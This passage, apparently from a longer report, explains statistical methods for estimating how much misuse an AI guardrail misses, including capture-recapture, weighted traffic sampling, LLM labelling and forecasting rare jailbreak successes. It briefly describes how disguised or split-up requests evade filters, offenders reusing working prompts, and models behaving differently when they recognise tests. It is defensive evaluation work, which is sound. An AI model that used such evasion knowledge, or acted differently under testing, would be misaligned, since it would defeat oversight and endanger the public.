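| The interval allows for losses in blocks | 56% | The interval allows for one idea leading a team to several finds |

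An operator can't tell from the estimate alone that a condition has failed. In one simulation, the logs lost an additional fifth of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The share of intervals containing the true value fell to 19%, but the intervals were hardly wider. The operator has to check how each list was made, for instance whether the red teams used the same sources.

Pairing a red team with a random sample of traffic meets the condition that the sources differ, and should work better than pairing two red teams. But it may still break the condition about what each source misses. The red team is unlikely to think of a very rare and obscure kind of misuse, and that misuse is unlikely to appear among 200 attempts, so the estimate would again be too low.

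### Overlap between language models

Language models could serve as cheap extra red teams, and researchers have begun to apply capture-recapture to what the models find. *VSAT*, a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that Theodoro cites, covers security audits of web applications by language models. It treats each audit "lens" as a separate catch and uses the overlap between lenses to estimate how complete the audit is. Theodoro describes this design but not its results. If the same model works through every lens, flaws that the model can't recognise will be missing from all of them, and the audit will look more complete than it is. Theodoro also mentions a project by Parit Kansal that used several language models as judges to count labelling errors. Its intervals were valid, but too wide to be more useful than a simple count of the errors found.

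Using models from different companies should reduce the problem. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) collected reviews of 18 pieces of work by a software team, with two to four models reviewing each piece separately. A person then confirmed 154 issues. Of these, 87 were found by only one model, 43 by two, 10 by three and 14 by four. Since more than half were found by only one model, there are probably quite a few issues that no model found.

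No model found more than 64% of the confirmed issues in the work it reviewed. Even that figure overstates the share of all issues found, because nearly every confirmed issue was one that at least one model had reported. The low overlap between the models' findings suggests that they have different strengths, but it isn't evidence that they miss different things. They could find different moderately difficult flaws and all miss the hardest ones. A guardrail team that measures its red teams against their combined list of findings will likewise overrate them, because the list leaves out whatever they all missed.

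False findings instead make the estimates too high. The security company Snyk (2026) ran each of its AI security reviews five times on the same code with the same prompt. Claude reported 161 findings that weren't on the reference list from Snyk's own scanner. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 appeared in all five. Some may be real flaws that the scanner missed, but any false ones would look just like rare discoveries. In the invented service, if 12 of the 24 kinds seen once were really harmless requests, the missing mass would be 12/188, or 6%, instead of 12%. Reviewers should therefore take particular care when checking attempts whose kind appears only once.

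### What counts as one kind

Kinds of misuse, unlike butterfly species, depend on how someone chooses to sort the attempts. A fake rental listing in Spanish could be counted as the same kind as one in English, as a different kind, or simply as fraud. The table shows how this choice affects the estimates for the same 200 attempts.

| How the reviewers sort the attempts | Kinds seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Missing mass | Chao's minimum |
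|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 60 | 24 | 10 | 12% | 89 |
| Merge 12 kinds seen once into common kinds | 48 | 12 | 10 | 6% | 55 |
| Split 5 kinds seen twice into two kinds each | 65 | 34 | 5 | 17% | 181 |
| Treat all misuse as one kind | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Treat every attempt as its own kind | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% | No finite value |

Splitting five small kinds, which together contain only ten of the 200 attempts, doubles Chao's minimum. The missing mass rises less, from 12% to 17%, which is another reason to prefer it to a count of kinds. Capture-recapture is about as sensitive as Chao's estimate. If the two red teams decided that only six of their 12 shared finds were the same, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would double to 200. If they matched finds less strictly and counted 18 as shared, it would fall to 67.

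The effect can be small when the items are easy to tell apart. In *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, Żatuchin (2026) asked language models 50 shopping questions, 15 times each in six configurations, and measured what share of the brands found in 15 answers would have appeared in just ten. The median was between 92.6% and 95.2%, depending on the configuration. After all 45,683 pieces of text that might be brands were judged again, it was between 89.5% and 94.7%. Reviewers will probably disagree more about misuse, because most kinds of misuse don't have names as brands do.

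A sensible definition of a "kind" of misuse depends on how the operator will use the estimate. Two attempts could count as the same kind if training on examples of one would probably teach the guardrail to catch the other. A Spanish rental scam would then be the same kind as an English one only if the guardrail handles both languages well. With this definition, the missing mass is the share of misuse that seeds based on the sample would not help the guardrail catch.

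The reviewers should define what counts as a kind of misuse before they start counting, because otherwise they could easily merge kinds until the result looked good. Two of them can then sort the same attempts separately. If their estimates of the missing mass are 8% and 17%, the operator should report both, because the error formulas account for random variation in the sample but not for disagreement about what a kind is.

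## How many misses are hidden in the traffic a guardrail lets through?

An operator needs real attempts at misuse to estimate either recall or missing mass, and the easiest to find are those its guardrail has flagged. Suppose the invented service's guardrail flags 30,000 conversations a month. Reviewers who read a random 1,000 of these would find that about 52% are real attempts at misuse. The operator would then estimate that the guardrail catches about 15,700 attempts a month, give or take 900.

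But recall is the number caught divided by the number caught plus the number missed, and any misses are among the other 9.97 million conversations. For the same set of flagged conversations, recall would be 100% if there were no misses and 24% if there were 50,000.

Trends in flagged cases are just as ambiguous. If the guardrail catches 20% more attempts next month, it may have improved, or people may have made more attempts. User reports don't resolve the ambiguity either. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation on the image-sharing platform Pinterest between confirmed user reports and how often users saw content that broke the rules.

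The operator therefore has to sample conversations that the guardrail did not flag, and the sample has to be truly random. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) examines a test set for the Grievance Dictionary, a weighted word list that scores text for 22 warning signs of violence, such as threats and fixation. Half of the 2,000 sentences had high scores, and the other half were labelled "random". But every "random" sentence scored near zero, so that half represented only text that the word list ignores.

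Even so, annotators had found at least a slight warning sign in 228 of those 1,000 low-scoring sentences, compared with 457 of the high-scoring ones. Most of the signs in the 228 were slight or ambiguous, and only 27 sentences had moderate or strong ones. The word list had given a score near zero to a third of the sentences with warning signs. It would miss a larger share in ordinary text, where low-scoring sentences probably far outnumber high-scoring ones.

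Tian and Rizoiu drew a random sample for their own benchmark before running the word list, and 12.9% of it contained warning signs. At that rate, a few hundred sentences are enough to find dozens of cases, but misuse of a chat service is much rarer.

### Reading conversations at random

The hypothetical guardrail's 4,300 misses make up about one in every 2,300 conversations it doesn't flag. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations would contain 1.3 misses on average, and 27% of such samples would contain none.

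Finding none does put a limit on how many there could be. Let p be the share of unflagged conversations that are misses. The chance that n random conversations include no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The largest p that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time satisfies

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3

So by the rule of three, p is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 clean conversations, the limit is 0.1%, or up to 9,970 misses among the 9.97 million. The guardrail's recall could then be as low as 61%.

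Finding a single miss would not help much. The best estimate would be about 3,300 misses, with a 95% interval from about 80 to 18,500. The interval for recall would run from 46% to over 99%.

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every miss they read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) allows for mistakes in calculating how many transcripts of AI agents must be checked to rule out a flaw rate of 5%. It assumes that people notice 80% of flaws and an automated scanner notices 50%, so people would need about 75 clean transcripts and the scanner about 120. The rule of three gives the same numbers if its limit is divided by r, the share of flaws the reader notices, which makes it 3/(n × r). If reviewers notice 80% of misses and find none in 3,000 conversations, the upper limit is therefore about 12,500 misses.

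Estimating the number of misses takes far more reading than putting a limit on it. If a sample contains k misses, that number typically varies by about √k by chance, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√k of the estimate. Getting within 25% requires k = (1.96/0.25)², or about 61 misses. At one miss per 2,300 conversations, reviewers would have to read about 143,000 conversations. They would then know that the guardrail misses between roughly 3,200 and 5,400 attempts a month and that its recall is between 74% and 83%. At a minute per conversation, the reading would take about 2,400 hours, more than a year of work for one person.

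The operator could spread the reading over a year, at 12,000 conversations a month. But it would learn only the year's average recall, which a new disguise that appeared in October would barely affect.

Some of this work may already be done, because finding the 200 random attempts for the missing-mass estimate would have required reading about 100,000 conversations. About 43 of those 200 attempts would be misses, which is enough to estimate the number of misses to within about 30%.

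### How Pinterest samples risky content more often

Pinterest has the same problem with rare violations, and Dobi and colleagues have measured them every day for more than a year. To reduce the work, they sample risky-looking items more often and have a language model label the sample.

Prevalence is the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. It equals the sum of C × Y over all items divided by the sum of C, where C is an item's number of views and Y is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if not. An image with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as an image with one view.

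Pinterest's safety models have already given most items a risk score s. Each item gets a sampling weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where ν and γ control how much views and risk scores matter, and ε is a small positive number. Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1, so the weight is simply C × (s + ε). An item's chance p of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

A sample drawn this way contains far too many violations, so the estimate has to undo the selection. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published the standard method in 1943. To estimate the total number of violating items from m draws, one counts each violating item in the sample as 1/p items and averages over the draws:

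estimated total = (1/m) × Σ Y/p

Each item is drawn with probability p and adds Y/p to the estimate when drawn, so on average it adds p × Y/p = Y. These averages sum to the true total, so the estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor or misleading.

Pinterest estimates a share of views instead of a number of items, so it divides one such estimate by another:

prevalence = Σ (C × Y/p) / Σ (C/p)

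Since p is proportional to C × (s + ε), each sampled item counts in proportion to 1/(s + ε). An item whose high score makes it 50 times as likely to be drawn counts one fiftieth as much.

The computer can draw the sample in one pass through the day's data. For each item, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(U)/w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the m items with the smallest results, so items with larger weights are more likely to be chosen. The formulas above allow the same item to be drawn twice, and this procedure does not, but the difference is small when the sample is a tiny part of the data.

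Sampling with risk scores, rather than by views alone, raised the share of violations in Pinterest's sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues don't publish the actual rates, which Pinterest treats as confidential.

As with any weighting, the calculation works only if every item could be selected. The number ε sets a floor to ensure this, and when a new item has no score, Pinterest assigns it a typical one, such as the day's median.

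A very low floor satisfies the mathematics but is little use in practice. Dobi and colleagues set the floor, ε, to one millionth in their simulations. If 10 million items had an average score of 0.01 and a million of them scored exactly zero, a sample of 100,000 would contain about one of that million. If the safety models failed to recognise some new kind of violation and scored it zero, the sample would almost certainly contain no examples of it.

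Sampling that relies too heavily on the scores also makes estimates of how common violations are less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% violated a policy, and drew 10,000 at a time. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. At γ = 4, violations made up about 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. The effective sample size had fallen to about 1% of the number of draws because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

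### When a language model labels the sample

Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three typical policies. Using a language model cuts the cost per label by about 95%. A model could therefore realistically label the 143,000 conversations that would take one reviewer more than a year, but its mistakes then become the main problem.

Let θ be the true share of violations, r the labeller's recall, and f its false positive rate. The share it reports is

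measured share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

If a million items have a base rate of 0.1%, 1,000 of them are violations. A labeller with 90% recall finds 900 of these. If it also wrongly labels just 0.1% of the harmless items as violations, it adds 999 false ones. The estimate is then 1,899, nearly double the true number.

Misses are even rarer among the invented service's unflagged conversations, at 0.043%, so the same labeller would do worse there. The table assumes that the labeller has 90% recall and, to exclude sampling error, that it labels all 9.97 million conversations.

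| Labeller's false positive rate | Misses it reports | Recall the operator would calculate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,870 | 80% |
| 0.01% | 4,870 | 76% |
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 53% |
| 1% | 103,500 | 13% |

The true figures are 4,300 misses and 78.5% recall. Overlooking a tenth of the misses barely affects the estimate, but a false positive rate of 1%, which would be excellent for most purposes, makes it useless. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling instructions mainly to reduce false positives.

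If r and f are known, the operator can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

This correction comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen on medical screening tests. Applying it to the third row of the table gives the true figure of 4,300.

But the corrected estimate is very sensitive to errors in f. If f were 0.1%, an operator who believed it was 0.12% would estimate about 2,100 misses, and one who believed it was 0.08% would estimate about 6,500. Measuring f to within 0.02 percentage points would require people to check about 96,000 harmless conversations, which would defeat the purpose of using a model.

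It takes less work to have people reread only the conversations that the labeller marks as misses. In a sample of 143,000 conversations, there would be about 200 of these, with about 56 real misses and 143 false alarms. Pinterest does something similar when a measured rate jumps. It relabels the same items and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to policy specialists, because false positives tend to push the measured rate up. The specialists usually find that these false positives are borderline content, so some errors come more from an unclear policy than from a careless labeller.

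Rereading the apparent misses does not find the ones the labeller failed to flag. The labeller's recall could be much lower than 90% on these conversations, because they all got past a guardrail, and whatever caused the guardrail to miss a violation may also cause the labeller to miss it. A test on handwritten prompts could easily overstate the labeller's recall. Dobi and colleagues address this by measuring the labeller's error rates on items drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample. This is the right approach, but when violations are rare, people have to read a great many random items to find the few that the labeller missed.

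The choice of labeller can affect how much misuse is found. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 points higher than a single human reviewer's, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points lower. An operator that switched labellers could therefore see misuse appear to rise or fall when nothing on the service had changed. Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. In both policy areas that Dobi and colleagues compared, a majority vote of three reviewers was more accurate than one reviewer.

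### Where risk scores help least

The operator of the invented service could use its guardrail's scores as risk scores. Suppose 100,000 of the unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold and the other 9.87 million scored far below it. The first group contains 2,500 of the 4,300 misses, and the second contains 1,800. The operator can label 3,000 conversations and sets the weights so that about 2,000 of them come from the first group.

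| | Near the threshold | Low-scored |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged conversations | 100,000 | 9,870,000 |
| Actual misses | 2,500 | 1,800 |
| Conversations in the sample | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Average number of misses in the sample | 50 | 0.2 |
| Misses that each one found represents | 50 | 9,870 |

The sample now contains about 50 misses, compared with one in a plain random sample of the same size. The operator can estimate quite well how many misses are near the threshold, with a range of 1,800 to 3,200.

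But there is an 83% chance that the 1,000 low-scored conversations contain no misses. The estimate for the whole service would then be about 2,500 misses, which is too low, and the estimated recall would be 86%. If the sample included one low-scored miss, the estimates would be about 12,400 misses and 56% recall. Over many samples, the estimated number of misses averages to the correct 4,300, but hardly any single sample gives a number close to that.

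If the 1,000 labeled conversations from the low-scored group include no misses, then by the rule of three, up to 3/1,000 of that group could still be misses, or about 30,000 conversations. The guardrail's recall could then be as low as 33%, compared with a lower limit of 61% when 3,000 conversations drawn entirely at random included no misses. By moving two thirds of its labels to the risky group, the operator found many more misses but weakened its guarantee about the rest of the traffic.

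To estimate the number of misses with low risk scores to within 25%, reviewers would have to read about 337,000 low-scored conversations. The guardrail's scores can't reduce that number, because they don't distinguish these misses from harmless conversations. Risk scores therefore help more with misses that the guardrail nearly caught than with those it scored low.

Dobi and colleagues' simulations don't test a guardrail that gives nearly all of its misses scores near 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their main simulation, only about three in a million violating items would score below 0.1. When they made the scores much worse, that share was still only about 1.5%, the estimates stayed unbiased, and the confidence interval grew by 63%. A disguise that completely fools a guardrail could push nearly all of its misses below that level, and if the sample contained none of them, the interval wouldn't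 widen to alert the operator.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found a milder version of the problem when they used automatic scores to decide which AI responses people should rate. Collecting more ratings for some score groups than others sometimes reduced the error, but it could also increase the error when the scores were confident and people's ratings of those responses varied a lot. They studied common outcomes, such as which of two answers people prefer. An operator would have even less chance of noticing that confident scores were wrong when misuse is rare.

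Scores from a different model would help if that model detected some of the misuse the guardrail misses. The operator could have a general model score every conversation the guardrail scored low, then sample more of those it rated suspicious. This would probably reveal some kinds of misuse the guardrail misses, but any misuse that both models score low would still be in the largest and least sampled group.

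### A review of 133 million contractor exchanges

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses a case that required a much larger search for a much rarer harm. Contractors hired and vetted by outside vendors converse with the company's models and give feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on these conversations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent flagged conversations to reviewers.

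After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that a person had sent for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from other work. Staff read all 62 transcripts from other work and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

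The 30 red-teaming transcripts are a small sample, so even if none of them was concerning, up to about 36 of the 378 still could be. Red-teaming would also be good cover for someone planning an attack, since asking dangerous questions is part of the job. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors.

Most of the uncertainty is about the transcripts Sonnet 5 did not flag. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading a random sample of them. Suppose the traffic contained M conversations with real misuse and Sonnet 5 had recall r, so it would have flagged r × M of them on average. If staff had read every flagged transcript and found no misuse, the rule of three would limit r × M to about 3, and therefore M to about 3/r. That is about three conversations if recall was 90%, but 30 if it was 10%.

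Sonnet 5's recall may have been high, because contractors had less need to disguise a request with the filters off, and general models are good at recognising blunt requests. But contractors may not have known the filters were off, and anyone with bad intentions had reason to worry that the vendor or Anthropic would read the transcripts. If Sonnet 5 judged each message separately, it could have missed the kinds of split-up requests and innocent code words that had already got past Anthropic's earlier filters.

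Reading random exchanges would have been a poor substitute for the screening. If staff had read 3,000 and found nothing, there could still have been 133,000 harmful ones. To rule out more than 100, they would have had to read about 4 million. A screening model is the only practical way to search for a harm this rare, and the strength of the conclusion depends on how well the model's recall has been measured. Anthropic could test recall by adding known harmful conversations to the traffic, but the people writing them might leave out the same disguises that Sonnet 5 misses.

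The gap was also a coverage error in Anthropic's monitoring. For eleven months, no random sample of the traffic passing through its biological filters, however large, could have included any of these exchanges. Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right worry, and considers it quite likely that someone who got around the filters did so through traffic they didn't cover, not with a jailbreak.

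Anthropic made the same kind of error when it searched its records for incidents in which Claude had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The first search left out a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review.

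The wider search found all four known incidents again. This is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall, because a search that finds only 47% of incidents would still find four out of four about 5% of the time. The four may also have been easier to find than any that remain, since earlier searches had already found them.

### Privacy limits on reading traffic

Reviewers at the invented service would have to read about 2,300 harmless conversations to find one miss by random reading, nearly all of them by people who have done nothing wrong. Pinterest's measurements are less intrusive because they concern posts, not private conversations. The labelling model receives a post's content and description but not users' identities, and Pinterest doesn't use the labels to take action against anyone. It also restricts access to the samples and limits how long it keeps them. A chat operator could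 adopt the same rules, but removing account details would protect its users less, since people often mention their names, employers or illnesses in their conversations.

If a model screens the conversations first, people in the earlier example would read about 200 instead of 143,000. They would still have to read some random conversations that the model labeled harmless, to find out what it missed.

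Operators can also study summaries of many similar conversations instead of reading individual ones. Anthropic has shared such grouped data with outside partners after checking whether sharing it would compromise users' privacy or safety. It shared most descriptions of what people had tried to misuse Claude for, but redacted descriptions of how they had bypassed its safeguards. Grouped data helps operators learn which kinds of misuse occur, but it is probably much less useful for estimating recall, because a miss that looks like an ordinary request will tend to be grouped with ordinary requests.

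Some conversations will remain off limits, for instance because a user has opted out or a business contract forbids reading them. The guardrail can still run on them, but nobody can check what it misses. Suppose a fifth of the invented service's unflagged conversations are off limits. If the operator assumes that misses are as common in these conversations as in the rest, it would estimate a recall of 78.5%. If misses were three times as common in them, recall would be 72%.

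## What can a small test say about failures at deployment scale?

Reviewing traffic reveals failures only after they have happened. For the most serious harms, such as help with a biological weapon, an operator would want to know before release whether any request is likely to get a harmful answer. A test of a few hundred requests may produce no harmful answers, but that is very weak evidence that millions of requests would produce none.

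### How rare failures become near certain

If each of n conversations has an independent chance p of failing, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

Suppose one conversation in a million ends in a serious failure.

| Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

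If one conversation in a million contains a failure, a test of 500 conversations would almost certainly find none, while the invented service, with 10 million conversations a month, would have about ten every month. By the rule of three, 500 conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above 0.6%, so the service could still have up to 60,000 failures a month. ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), so one failure per million messages would mean more than 2,500 failures a day.

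Counting failures also loses information, because it treats all safe answers alike. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. Some of this increase may come from errors by the model that judged the answers. If it wrongly labelled one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests that received only safe answers would appear to fail at least once.

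### Extending the tail of a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. They start with the small probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They then apply extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods higher than any on record.

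They first measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier query. Let S be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest score in the test, S is roughly 1/(m + 1), for the second highest it is 2/(m + 1), and so on. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln S = aψ + b

The riskiest of n deployment queries should score about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast, which they convert back into a probability:

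ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

The line depends on an assumption about the tail. For many different distributions, the distribution of the largest value in a big sample tends toward one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which ln S falls in a straight line at high scores.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and 0.1% have a probability of at least one in 10,000. A line through these two points, instead of the usual ten, has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5.

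| Queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

The riskiest query in the test would almost always be refused, but a million queries are forecast to include one that succeeds about once in every 15 tries.

The same line also gives the share of queries above any chosen risk. Here, about one query in 2.6 million would have at least a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries, which can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer would produce about ten.

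Jones and colleagues tested language models, not separate guardrails. A guardrail usually gives the same text the same score every time, so it either blocks a request or lets it through. An operator could still measure the elicitation probability of the whole system, or base the risk score on how close a harmful request comes to falling below the guardrail's threshold. These methods would be most useful for serious harms that never got through in testing. The invented guardrail misses more than a fifth of all misuse, so its operator doesn't need extreme-value theory to predict ordinary misses.

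### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries seeking harmful information. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be to elicit harmful output. To save computation, in most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence.

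The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An average of 1.7 means that the 28% of forecasts outside a factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000.

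The results were better in a smaller experiment closer to real misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of the harmful information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test gave an error of 0.47, a factor of three. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the change 75% of the time.

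These experiments extrapolated by at most about a factor of a thousand. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, and they have no evidence that the line stays straight that far.

A later test, reported in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), was less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. They used 44 test prompts, about as many as the invented operator's staff wrote. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the forecasts for all eleven models were too low, and the true value was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently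 easier to forecast.

The test and deployment prompts in that experiment were random draws from the same collection, so a mismatch between them can't be the explanation. The tail may have curved upward, or the small test may have missed rare kinds of prompt. With only 44 prompts, the ten highest scores are nearly a quarter of the test, too large a share to count as a tail.

Forecasts can also be too high. The method tends to treat the highest test score as more common than it is, which makes the forecast too high on average even when the tail is perfectly straight. This may be partly why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' main forecasts were too low. Some scores also level off near a maximum while the line keeps rising. In another of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, forecasts of the probability of a harmful word were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000.

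### When test queries differ from real ones

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A handwritten set breaks this assumption, so a forecast based on one can be too high or too low.

Suppose the 1,000 queries in the worked example are expert jailbreaks, but only one real attempt in 100 is that skilled and the rest are harmless. Then 100,000 real attempts include about 1,000 like those in the test. The riskiest attempt should have an elicitation probability of about 0.01%, but the operator would forecast 1.7%, which is 170 times too high.

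Prompts that merely sound more alarming than real requests have the opposite effect. Golchin and Wetter found that models refuse overtly alarming wording more reliably, so such prompts would make the forecast too low. Even small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to disguise them. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% to 45%. Testing a seed in one wording therefore gives little evidence of how the model will respond to the other ways people might ask.

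A handwritten set can also leave out the dangerous part of the tail. Suppose one real attempt in 10,000 uses a disguise that works half the time. About ten of 100,000 attempts would use it, and about five would succeed. The operator would still forecast a 1.7% chance of success for the riskiest query, when the true chance is 50%. A random sample of 1,000 real attempts also has a 90% chance of missing the disguise, but a random sample of 50,000 would almost certainly include it. A set of 50,000 handwritten prompts would still miss it if none of the writers knew of the disguise.

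Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of a mismatch between test and deployment prompts in a game where the prompts are attempts to make a model reveal a password. When they took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled. Training the model so that its worst failures followed the line used for the forecast greatly reduced the error. But this training requires many prompts like those in deployment, which a team with forty seed prompts doesn't have.

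Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the items in each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The standard tests were mostly coding tasks, exam questions and checks for scheming, so the figure for harmful seeds could differ. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, forecasts of failures from handwritten prompts will be too low.

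Measuring each query more precisely doesn't solve these problems. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed to estimate how often a model responds harmfully by a factor of 10 to 20. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight the answers to undo the change, much as Pinterest does after oversampling risky items. Liu and colleagues use the original model, pausing it partway through its answers and generating more continuations of those that seem to be turning harmful. Both methods start with prompts that someone has supplied, so they would measure forty seeds more precisely without making them more representative.

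Angell and colleagues successfully forecast the risk of unseen queries, but the test was easy. They randomly split the 7,725 reworded requests into a forecast set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). Almost every original request therefore had reworded versions in both sets, and the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the forecast set.

A team without its own traffic could start from public conversations, as OpenAI did with WildChat, but forecasts based on them are less accurate for some kinds of failure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors in the WildChat forecasts were about 37 times larger for the misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, which those conversations barely cover.

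### Offenders who search for failures

Even a perfectly representative test predicts only what happens when queries arrive at random. But an offender searches for a query that works, then reuses it. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets a harmful answer every time. Random queries would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. If the person who finds that wording posts it on a forum and 500 others copy it, there would be about 501 successes.

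Simple retrying is easier to forecast than searching. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the results of a few tries at each harmful request to predict how many requests would succeed after many more. If A(n) is the share that succeed within n tries, then for large n and N,

A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

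where α measures how quickly the remaining requests start to succeed. If 60% succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000. The ranking of attacks can change along the way. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first try but more successful by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues assume that tries at the same request are independent, which an offender who learns from each refusal would violate. They also warn that their forecasts may not hold if the mix of requests changes.

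Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt and that people may use a more capable model in new ways, but they tested neither possibility. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many risks, and suggest building tests from earlier usage or a small trial release. Developers could also search for failures directly, but Jones and colleagues point out that they can find failures too rare to occur in use, or miss real ones by searching in the wrong place.

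They also suggest continuing to forecast after release. A developer would track the highest elicitation probability in real traffic, update the line as new queries arrive, and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. Using real requests instead of handwritten seeds would remove much of the mismatch between the two. It could also give some warning if an offender's attempts become steadily more successful before one fully works. But a forecast can't account for an unrelated jailbreak that someone posts later, and for the most serious harms, responding after the first success may be too late.

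## How should a limited number of examples be chosen and renewed?

The staff of the invented chat service wrote its first 40 seeds about whatever came to mind. Suppose the operator can now produce 200 examples. Survey statisticians would advise it to start with the sample design, which sets the groups to draw examples from and the number to take from each.

### Why the full grid is too large

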